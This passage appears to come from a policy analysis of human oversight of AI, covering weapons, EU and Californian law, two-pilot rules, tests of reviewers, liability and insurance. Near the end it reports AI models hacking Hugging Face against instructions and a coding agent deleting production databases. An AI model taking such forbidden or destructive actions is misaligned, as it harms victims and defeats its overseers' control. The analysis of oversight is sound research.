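The theory supports a role for human judgement more strongly than it supports human approval of every strike. A commander can exercise judgement before a mission by specifying where and when a drone may attack, and what kinds of target, much as traders set limits for an algorithm. This works well if she can foresee the situations that matter, but her instructions cannot account for a column of refugees that unexpectedly enters the area later that day.

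Ramos (2026) argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that AI should only advise in ground combat, because people there have to infer intentions from confused scenes. He draws on a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised them to fire. They shot one fellow Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by detecting contradictions in the reports.

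Ramos's own example shows that human judgement can fail even when the person is well trained and has plenty of information, so it supports using AI as a second reviewer at least as much as it supports keeping a human in charge. His claim that AI is structurally unable to replace people in close combat seems too confident given how quickly the technology has improved. But he allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace. Weapons in these places are often fast, so some of the settings that demand speed are also ones where machines can recognise targets.

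### Friendly fire and accidental war

An army suffers most of the harm when its weapons hit its own soldiers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A review by the US Defense Science Board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. Allies may refuse to fly near a weapon with such a record, which gives its owner a strong reason to improve it or involve people in its decisions again.

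Suppose a unit sends out 100 drones. With a pilot approving each strike, they destroy 40 enemy vehicles and no friendly ones. Without approval, they destroy 60 enemy vehicles and three friendly ones. If the army gives one friendly loss the same weight as ten enemy losses, the 20 extra enemy vehicles destroyed don't make up for the three friendly ones, which count as 30, so it should keep the pilots. If jamming would limit the pilots to destroying ten enemy vehicles, the drones would destroy 50 more without approval, which outweighs the same friendly losses. The army could therefore reasonably require approval on some days and not on others, depending on the jamming.

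An army could use autonomous drones only where it has no troops of its own. This would remove the risk of friendly fire but not the risk to civilians, and the army has less reason to prevent civilian deaths than deaths among its own soldiers unless its government, its allies or the courts hold it responsible. We should therefore expect armies to keep human approval near their own soldiers longer than near enemy towns. A shop has a similar incentive to check large refunds more carefully than refusals, because a wrong refusal harms the customer rather than the shop.

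Accidental attacks on other countries can be even more harmful. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member whose support Ukraine needs. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. The Financial Times reports that, according to one theory within Latvia's military, the drones were aimed at a Russian oil facility but locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly after jamming had disrupted them. If so, the autonomous targeting that protected the drones against jamming also helped to send them into the wrong country. Latvia did not treat the accident as an attack, but a country on worse terms with Ukraine might have.

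Automatic firing is most dangerous in a crisis short of war, when most suspicious contacts are harmless. Suppose an automatic defence system correctly classifies 99% of the aircraft it detects. In a war where half of 1,000 contacts are hostile, it shoots at 495 enemy aircraft and five harmless ones. In a crisis where only one in 1,000 is hostile, it shoots at about ten harmless aircraft for every enemy, and any of those mistakes could start an unintended war.

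A government can have good reason to let weapons fire without human approval during a war but not before it starts. Deciding whether to switch weapons to automatic is usually much slower than deciding whether to fire, so leaders can consult their commanders and wait for better information. But if each side fears that the other has already switched, both have a reason to switch early, when mistaken attacks are most likely to turn a crisis into a war.

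## Laws that require a human decision

A government can order companies to keep people involved in their decisions, although nobody can order two hostile armies to do so. Some governments already require this for loans, medical care and airliners. Such laws challenge the fourth premise, that nobody can force competitors to keep consulting people. How well the laws work depends on how often regulators catch companies that disobey and whether the people consulted can do anything useful.

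### Fines in the two-firm game

With the running numbers, a firm that stops consulting people takes 8 from its rival, saves 2 in consultation costs and bears 6 of the harm it causes, so it comes out ahead by 4. A fine makes skipping unprofitable if

chance of detection × fine > a + c − sH.

The expected fine therefore has to exceed 4. If the regulator catches half of the firms that skip, a fine of just over 8 is enough. If it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 40, which is most of the 48 that an obedient firm earns.

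The fine has to be even higher if outsiders bear more of the harm. If the firm bears only 5% of it, the firm gains 9 by skipping the human decision, so with a 10% chance of detection the fine must exceed 90 to deter it. Violations may also be hardest to detect in these cases, because the victims may not know about the error.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, caps a large company's fine for breaking the rules on automated decisions at 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is at most 0.4% of turnover. A lender that could save 2% of turnover by dismissing its human reviewers would still gain by breaking the law, unless it feared a worse penalty, such as an order to stop using the system.

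A law that binds every seller in a market also protects the firms that obey it. Each firm earns 48 if both consult humans and 44 if neither does. Firms in this position therefore have a reason to support the law, as long as they expect the regulator to enforce it against their rivals. But if the law binds only domestic firms and a foreign rival skips consultation, the domestic firm earns 40 and the rival earns 52. The domestic firm would earn 44 if it could skip consultation too.

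Firms have a third option, nominal review. Suppose a firm pays 0.5 for a few employees who immediately approve every decision. They prevent no errors and cause no delay, so if *a* comes from speed, the firm still takes 8 from its rival. It earns 50 + 8 − 6 − 0.5 = 51.5, and an inspector who only checks that it has reviewers will never fine it. A badly designed law could therefore replace open automation with nominal review and prevent very little harm.

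### Automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a person doesn't have to invoke the right for it to apply.

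The prohibition has three exceptions. A company can automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This lets them appeal, but a human may not be consulted until after the refusal has taken effect. Appeals are also a poor way to choose which refusals a human reviews. If 2% of rejected applicants appeal, a human reviews only their cases, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong.

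The main case on Article 22, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ her score but kept the details of the calculation secret. It argued that the lenders made the actual decisions, which would have put its scores outside Article 22.

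The court disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies circumvent the law. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the uncertain part of the case was whether a score counted as a decision, since SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically and refusing credit was clearly serious enough.

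The judgment makes it harder to evade Article 22 by splitting a decision between two companies. It also suggests a test for whether human review is nominal, based on how often people depart from the machine's recommendation. But "draws strongly" sets no numerical threshold. A bank whose staff overrule one low score in a hundred probably fails the test, and one whose staff overrule one in three probably passes, but it is unclear where the line falls between those rates. Enforcement was also slow. OQ complained in October 2018, the regulator rejected her complaint in 2020, and the court ruled in December 2023.

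*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that organisations use in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output in any particular case, and stop the system.

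However, Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to ask these people before a decision takes effect. A lender could let an AI system decide every application while an employee watches for problems and can press a stop button. Having a human on the loop in this way might satisfy Article 14, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still restrict automatic refusals.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking someone out of a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each of them misses 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 16%, though the benefit is smaller if both are looking at the same blurred photograph. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where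 it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption could cover many of the cases in which a false match does the most damage.

The high-risk requirements, including Article 14, do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices.

### Firing workers and denying care in California

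In 2026, California's legislature passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier version. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), the bill would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, and would require a person to review any such decision that relied primarily on one. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* adds that the reviewer would also have to corroborate the decision, and that workers could find out whether AI was involved and ask to see the data.

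The duty to corroborate may matter more than the duty to review. PYMNTS reported that the March version of the bill called for supporting evidence such as manager evaluations or witness interviews. A manager can approve a dismissal in seconds, but interviewing a witness takes longer and leaves a record that an inspector can check. The interview also gives her information that the AI system may not have had.

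A California law on health insurance, SB 1120, is more specific about who must decide. Since 2025, an insurer may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity only if a licensed physician or another qualified health professional makes that decision. This person must consider the patient's medical history and the recommendation of whoever requested the treatment. The law still lets AI approve care by itself.

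Requiring a person for denials but not approvals makes sense for the same reason as with a shop's refunds. The insurer pays for wrong approvals, but patients suffer most from wrong denials. Competition is therefore most likely to remove people from denials, and a law that covers only those costs less than one that requires a person for every decision.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

Airlines provide a longer test of such laws. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights by jets and by any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Each pilot can check the other's actions and take over the controls. Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. This could lead to flights with only one pilot, so it is the kind of risky small step described in the fifth premise.

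EASA commissioned a study of whether the change would be as safe as the current arrangement. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a survey and experiments in two flight simulators. They identified several problems with leaving one pilot alone for up to two and a half hours:

- A colleague notices that a pilot has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average, according to one simulation. Existing sensors are less reliable, especially if the pilot is only partly impaired.
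- A pilot who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes, but an emergency may not wait that long.
- No existing technology can replace all of the second pilot's checks. In one simulated flight, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the other pilot returned.
- Healthy pilots need a toilet break about every two hours.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA wanted more research and new cockpit technology before it could recommend single-pilot flights. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) called the pause temporary and said Airbus would probably continue its own research. IFALPA, the international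 pilots' federation, then cited the study in a paper for the United Nations' civil aviation organisation, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. The study supports this conclusion for current cockpits, though pilots have an obvious interest in it.

The two-pilot rule has survived partly because it is easy to enforce. An inspector can count the pilots in a cockpit, so a violation is almost certain to be detected. An airline that obeys therefore doesn't have to compete in Europe with one that flies the same aircraft with a single pilot. The burden of proof also falls on whoever wants to remove the human. A manufacturer has to show that the new arrangement is as safe as the old one, whereas a bank's customers usually have to show that its AI treated them wrongly.

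It is less clear how much cost pressure the rule has withstood. Rutten and colleagues expected letting one pilot sleep to save little money unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. Flying with one pilot throughout would save much more. If pilots account for 10% of an airline's costs, halving their number would save 5%, which is a lot in an industry with thin margins. No regulator who believes one pilot is safe enough has yet had to decide whether to keep the rule. Regulators have accepted smaller crews before, since airliners used to carry a flight engineer until automation took over that job.

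### Whether people can do the job

The main objection to these laws is that people may not be able to do what the law expects of them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies and identifies two problems. First, the evidence suggests that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because agencies and vendors can point to the human who is supposed to catch the errors, and can blame that person if an algorithm harms someone.

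Green also points out that when a law restricts only "solely" automated decisions, an agency can escape it by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Reviewers may overturn correct decisions or introduce their own biases, so a law that makes overrides easier can make decisions worse.

This is a serious objection to a rule such as Article 14. A stop button doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell when to press it, and warning her about automation bias may not prevent the bias. Green's study is about governments, but companies use the same kinds of reviewers and often have more reason to hurry them. The objection applies less to the second pilot, who has long training, direct access to the instruments and a strong personal interest in landing safely.

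Some of the failures also come from how organisations arrange the work. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. An employer can change this by hiring more people. Green also says that people may not be good at evaluating these decisions, which is harder to fix.

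Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, found that systems giving people direct answers, rather than helping them deliberate, were associated with growing reliance. When such a system later gave wrong advice, this reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors. A reviewer may therefore pass a test in her first week and fail it a year later.

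Green recommends moving the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before starting. Like EASA's approach, this requires evidence before the change. Requiring this for every hiring tool or chatbot would be slow and expensive, but it seems reasonable for decisions about benefits, policing or medical care.

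### Duties an inspector could test

Lawmakers could partly answer Green by requiring companies to show that their reviewers catch errors. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 says how long a reviewer must spend on a case or how many mistakes she should find. Consider a lender whose AI recommends 2,000 refusals a month, with reviewers who each work 160 hours a month and cost $40 an hour. A regulator could impose four duties:

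| Duty | Monthly cost | How the lender could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at least 15 minutes on each refusal | $20,000 for 500 hours | Reviewers leave files open while doing other work |
| Include 100 seeded errors, which are cases with a known mistake | About $5,000, if each takes an hour to write and 15 minutes to review | Managers warn reviewers or choose obvious mistakes |
| Publish the override rate | Very little, if the software already records decisions | Reviewers overturn a few harmless cases |
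| Employ one full-time reviewer per 500 refusals | $25,600 for four people | Managers give reviewers other tasks |

These costs overlap because the four reviewers have enough time to spend 15 minutes on every real and seeded case. All four duties together would cost about $29,600 a month, or just under $15 per refusal. If the lender also grants 3,000 loans a month and earns $600 on each before staff costs, the duties would cost about 1.6% of those earnings. Most lenders could afford this if their competitors had to pay it too.

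A minimum review time is the easiest duty to explain, but reviewers can sit through it without paying attention. It also wastes time on easy cases. A regulator could instead set an average of 15 minutes, so that reviewers could spend three minutes on a simple refusal and an hour on a difficult one.

Seeded errors measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, which is what the law is meant to achieve. Airport security already uses this method: X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons into scans of real bags. If the lender's reviewers catch 60% of mistakes, a test with 100 seeded errors will usually give a result between 50% and 70%. With only 20, the result could be off by 20 percentage points, so small companies would need to combine results from several months. The lender must remove the fake cases before they affect anybody. An outside auditor should write them so that managers can't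 make the test too easy.

Seeding may also help reviewers stay alert. If 1% of the AI's refusals are wrong, reviewers see 20 mistakes in 2,000 cases. Adding 100 seeded errors raises the share of mistakes to nearly 6%. People tend to miss more errors when automation is consistently accurate, so the higher share could improve the review of real cases. Reviewers might learn to recognise the seeded errors, and the auditor would have to allow for that.

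Published override rates are mainly useful for comparing companies. If most lenders overturn 4% of the AI's refusals and one overturns 0.1%, the regulator knows which lender to test first with seeded errors. Publication would also give rejected applicants evidence for a complaint or a claim for damages.

The staffing duty prevents a company from letting volume grow without adding reviewers, as happened with the accountant who checked payments. The ratio should be based on all refusals, because a company that had to hire a reviewer for every 500 flagged cases could save money by flagging fewer. But a fixed ratio would become wasteful if the AI got much better. Regulators could require fewer reviewers at companies with low error rates in independent checks, much as EASA might accept a smaller crew if manufacturers could prove it was safe.

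Such tests would change the two-firm game by making nominal review detectable. A firm that used nominal review gained 3.5 over an honest competitor. If seeded errors expose such a firm half the time, a fine of just over 7 would remove the gain.

Tests can't make people good at a task that is beyond them. Suppose the lender gives its reviewers enough time and training, and they still catch only 10% of the seeded errors. Green's objection would then be right for that task, and the regulator should stop treating human review as a safeguard. It could require a different kind of check, or forbid the AI system until the lender finds a check that works. Without the test, the lender could keep presenting its reviewers as protection for its customers.

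### Do governments weaken these rules to compete?

Even a good rule might not last if governments compete for business as companies do. The EU's postponement of Article 14 looks like an example, although *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay to late preparation. Technical standards and guidance were not ready, and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. According to the regulation, keeping the original date of August 2026 would have risked raising companies' costs significantly.

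These reasons are plausible. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that standards help companies turn legal requirements into practical processes. A lender told only that people must be able to oversee its system "effectively" doesn't know whether it needs two reviewers or twenty. The National Law Review warns organisations not to treat the amendment as a broad pause in European regulation. The amendment did not change Article 14's requirements, and it added bans on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

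The passages that justify the delay don't mention foreign competitors. That is weak evidence about motives, because few governments would state in a law that they were reducing protection to help their own companies. The EU's next steps will be better evidence. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and the rules take effect, the stated reasons were probably the real ones. If the standards are ready but the EU postpones the rules again, competition becomes a more likely explanation.

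Other parts of the Omnibus soften the law permanently. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The regulation says the old duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. Reviewers need to understand AI to notice its errors, so the change could weaken human oversight even though Article 14 stays the same.

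The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption for products already on the market. If a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A developer that launches in November 2027 could therefore have lower costs than one that launches in January 2028. The exemption rewards developers for hurrying, though the advantage may not last long for AI products that change often.

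In response to concern for business, California legislators gave up advance notice to workers but kept the requirement for a human decision. HR Dive reports that when Newsom vetoed the 2025 bill, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" and overly broad restrictions. JD Supra's *Employer Guide to California's New Workplace Laws Coming in 2026 (and Beyond)* lists potential harm to California businesses among his concerns. The bill's supporters then made it easier to comply with. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* explains that the new version, as introduced, dropped the duty to notify workers before using an AI system but still required a person to make the final decision. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, reports that it passed by 53 votes to 14 in the Assembly and 28 to 10 in the Senate.

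A government also has different interests from a company. In the two-firm game, a domestic firm that must consult people while its foreign rival skips consultation ends up 4 worse off than if it skipped too. But its consultation prevents harm of 20, including 14 that would have fallen on outsiders. If those outsiders live in the same country, the government should keep the rule even if no other country adopts it. It may still give in to the firm, because the firm knows exactly how much it loses under the rule, while the people the rule protects may not know that they benefit.

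Laws are also harder to avoid when the customers or workers are located where they apply. A bank that lends to people in Germany can't avoid German rules by moving its computers to another country, and an employer can't easily move a Californian warehouse. The rules can also bind foreign companies that want to do business there. Governments have much less reason to keep such rules on their own when the harm falls abroad or the work can move, as some AI development can, unless other governments agree to the same rules.

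## Liability and insurance

A government can also let firms choose their own safeguards and make them pay for the damage they cause. Liability raises s, the share of the harm that a firm bears. In the two-firm game, a firm gains a + c = 10 by skipping consultation and, at s = 0.3, bears 6 of the harm. If the law raises s to 0.6, the firm bears 12 and so loses 2 by skipping, whether or not its rival consults. Each firm therefore consults without a regulator having to tell it how.

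Raising s from 0.3 to 0.6 would take a lot of successful claims. At s = 0.3, outsiders bear 14 of the harm, and they would have to recover 6 of it, or 43%. Recovering more than 29% would be enough to end the trap. If they recovered only a tenth, s would rise to 0.37 and both firms would still skip.

Unlike a fine for having no reviewer, liability for harm can make nominal review unprofitable. A firm that pays 0.5 for employees who approve everything still causes the full harm. When s = 0.6 and its rival consults, the firm therefore earns 45.5, less than the 46 it would earn by openly skipping review. This holds only if the firm has to pay for harm regardless of how careful it appeared.

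### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm its activity causes, whatever precautions it took. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) gives dynamite blasting as the standard American example of strict liability, because debris can land somewhere unexpected even when everyone is careful.

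Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what other firms do, so a firm that stops consulting people may not be found negligent if its competitors have stopped too. Suppose two firms compete, and each bears 60% of the harm it causes if it falls below the industry's usual standard and 30% if it meets it. While both consult people, each earns 48, and one that stopped alone would be negligent and earn 46. Once both have stopped, neither is below the usual standard and each earns 44, but one that resumed alone would earn 40. Liability for negligence can therefore preserve consultation where it is already normal, but it may not restore it once firms have stopped.

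Courts can find a firm careless even when it followed industry custom. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies did not supply radios. The judge, Learned Hand, later suggested that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The payments company made the same comparison about its accountant, but a court counts harm to everyone. In the two-firm game, consultation costs 2 and prevents harm of 20, so a court that applied Hand's test would find both firms careless even if the whole industry had stopped consulting humans.

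A rejected applicant would have to prove how many errors a human reviewer would have caught, which is difficult because the lender holds the records. The law professor Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, argues that proof is even harder with the most capable AI, because developers themselves cannot verify whether a model will behave as intended. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI had told them not to hack, trained them to obey and isolated the test environment. Weil therefore argues for strict liability for developing such models, as there is for keeping wild animals.

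Strict liability also makes firms pay for harm that no reviewer could have prevented. A firm pays for that harm whether or not it consults humans, so this doesn't affect its decision to consult them, but the expense may drive some firms out of useful activities. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push developers to take over their customers' lines of business.

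### What European law covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, imposes a form of strict liability for products that reach the market after that date. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software counts as a product even if customers only use it over the internet, and that companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses.

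EU countries have been slow to write the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its implementing law, while ten other countries, including Germany and Poland, had published drafts. In a country that misses the deadline, victims may have to rely on the old rules for a while. The directive generally doesn't let countries adopt stricter or weaker versions, so once it applies, a government has little room to attract companies by weakening it.

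The directive will probably do more for physical safety than for most decisions that risk losing a human reviewer. It covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. A customer who doesn't get a refund she was owed has lost only money, so the directive wouldn't cover her loss. The directive also targets companies that make or supply products, and a lender that uses AI to assess applicants isn't supplying the AI to them.

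Even for injuries, the directive is less strict than the rule for dynamite, because the victim has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. An AI system that makes occasional mistakes isn't necessarily defective, and expectations could fall if products without human supervision became normal.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves national claims for breach of contract or fault in place. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made fault claims easier to prove when AI caused the harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. The withdrawal is therefore better evidence than the postponement of Article 14 that governments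 give up protections to compete. It may not be final, since Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough.

Britain is considering a similar change to its product law. Its Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, but doesn't expect to make its final report until late 2027.

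### Air Canada's chatbot

It is fairly easy to hold a company responsible for what its AI tells a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt flew and applied within the 90 days, but could not get the money.

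In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 including interest and fees.

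The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, but the reasoning is simple enough that other courts will probably reach the same result. This case was unusually easy to prove, though, because Moffatt had a screenshot and the airline's own page contradicted the chatbot.

### American law on AI agents

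The United States had no federal statute on liability for AI agents in November 2026, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The law firm argues that existing law covers many cases. Nearly every state recognises contracts that software makes without human review, so a company whose agent orders too much stock probably has to pay for it. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed. A court in California let a job applicant pursue the software company Workday for discrimination, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Neither court decided whether the company was liable.

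These rules are harder to apply to harm that nobody intended or expected. If an OpenAI employee had hacked Hugging Face to do well on a work assignment, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired and trained that person carefully. As Weil explains, this rule does not apply to AI, which is neither an employee nor a legal person. The main federal hacking law also requires intent. In The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, the law professor Ryan Calo sees the possibility of "victims without perpetrators", because a company may not have foreseen what its model would do.

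Legislators have proposed ways to close this gap. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which could make companies that build or run agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would go further towards strict liability. If an AI system did something for which a human would be liable, and neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model was at fault, the developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Congress eager to act on AI, but the liability rules before it are still only proposals.

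### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can use contracts to pass losses on. Dickinson Wright describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms don't necessarily discourage businesses from consulting humans. If a shop decides whether a clerk reviews refunds, the shop should bear the losses from skipping the review, and under these terms it does. But the provider then has less reason to build a system that flags the right cases for review.

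American banks have done something similar with agents that customers bring themselves. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase's new agreement treats everything such an agent does as authorised by the customer. Wells Fargo allows agents at the customer's own risk. Customers who would lose the money have a good reason to make the agent ask before it pays anyone, though most know less than a bank about what can go wrong. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that the banks' warnings don't automatically override federal protection against unauthorised transfers.

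### What insurers charge for

Insurance can undo the effect of liability. Suppose liability has raised s to 0.6, and a firm buys a policy that covers the extra 6. If the premium is the same whether or not the firm consults people, skipping consultation again costs the firm only 6 and brings in 10, so the firm is back in the trap. If the insurer charges 6 more to firms without human review, skipping costs 12 again. Because its own money is at stake, an insurer could then act as a private inspector, checking whether firms consult people.

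Most insurance today seems closer to the flat premium. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and some in the industry consider such warnings a sales campaign.

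Insurers have started to exclude AI from these policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI from a company's general liability cover. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) quotes a lawyer who says more and more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use these forms. Some insurers have been hesitant, and *The coverage gap* (aicentral) reports that AIG requested exclusions but said it had "no plans to implement" them immediately.

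When an insurance policy excludes losses caused by AI, a solvent firm has to cover them itself, which gives it more reason to consult people. But the firm has to know about the exclusion, and Lucas (2026) warns insurance brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that most of their clients haven't checked whether their policies have one.

One reason for insurers to exclude AI errors from coverage is that many firms use the same few models. Suppose 10,000 insured firms each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. If their errors are independent, the insurer will almost always pay between $70 million and $130 million. If one faulty model would cause all the errors at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The average payout is $100 million in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss.

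Cyber insurers, by contrast, have added explicit cover for AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The cover is often small and may not apply to damage caused by a company's own agent. In April 2026 a coding agent used valid credentials to delete the production databases of PocketOS Software in nine seconds, whereas cyber policies are usually written for break-ins. The article suggests that the more autonomy a company gives its AI, the less of the damage its policy may cover. This could discourage full autonomy, though insurers did not intend it to.

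A few insurers examine the AI before they cover it. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests models for weaknesses, checks how the client manages risk and refuses to cover medical diagnosis. Armilla's head of policy says that AI intended to replace human oversight challenges the logic of existing insurance. In *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, Snape (2026) reports the broker Lockton's warning that insurers might assess and price autonomous transactions differently as human safeguards become less effective. Before insurers could offer a discount to firms whose reviewers catch errors, they would need to know how much review reduces claims, and Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that they have little data on losses caused by AI.

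### Harm that nobody pays for

A firm cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose a firm worth $50 million runs an AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and human review costing $200,000 a year would prevent that damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year, so the review is worth its cost. But the firm can lose at most $50 million, so its own expected loss is only $50,000 a year, or 5% of the expected harm, even if the law makes it liable for all the damage. The firm therefore saves money by skipping the review.

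Weil proposes requiring developers to carry insurance from the time they first use a model internally, so that victims could collect more than the developer is worth. An insurer that expected to pay $1 million a year would have good reason to insist on the $200,000 review. For risks too large to insure, Weil suggests that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents, in proportion to the catastrophe that could have happened. A company would then pay for a large risk while it still had the money. These damages would be hard to set, because a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never occurred.

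Victims also have to find out who harmed them. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack on its systems but couldn't identify the model responsible until OpenAI came forward. A less honest company might have stayed silent. Open-source models make it harder to identify who is responsible, because anyone can change and run them. A rejected job applicant who never learns that the decision was wrong has no reason to sue.

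Small losses spread over many people rarely lead to claims. If Air Canada's chatbot had misled 1,000 passengers as it misled Moffatt, they would have lost about C$650,000 in total. If only Moffatt had claimed, the airline would have paid about C$800, roughly 0.1% of the harm. Class actions and regulators can combine such cases, but only after someone notices the pattern.

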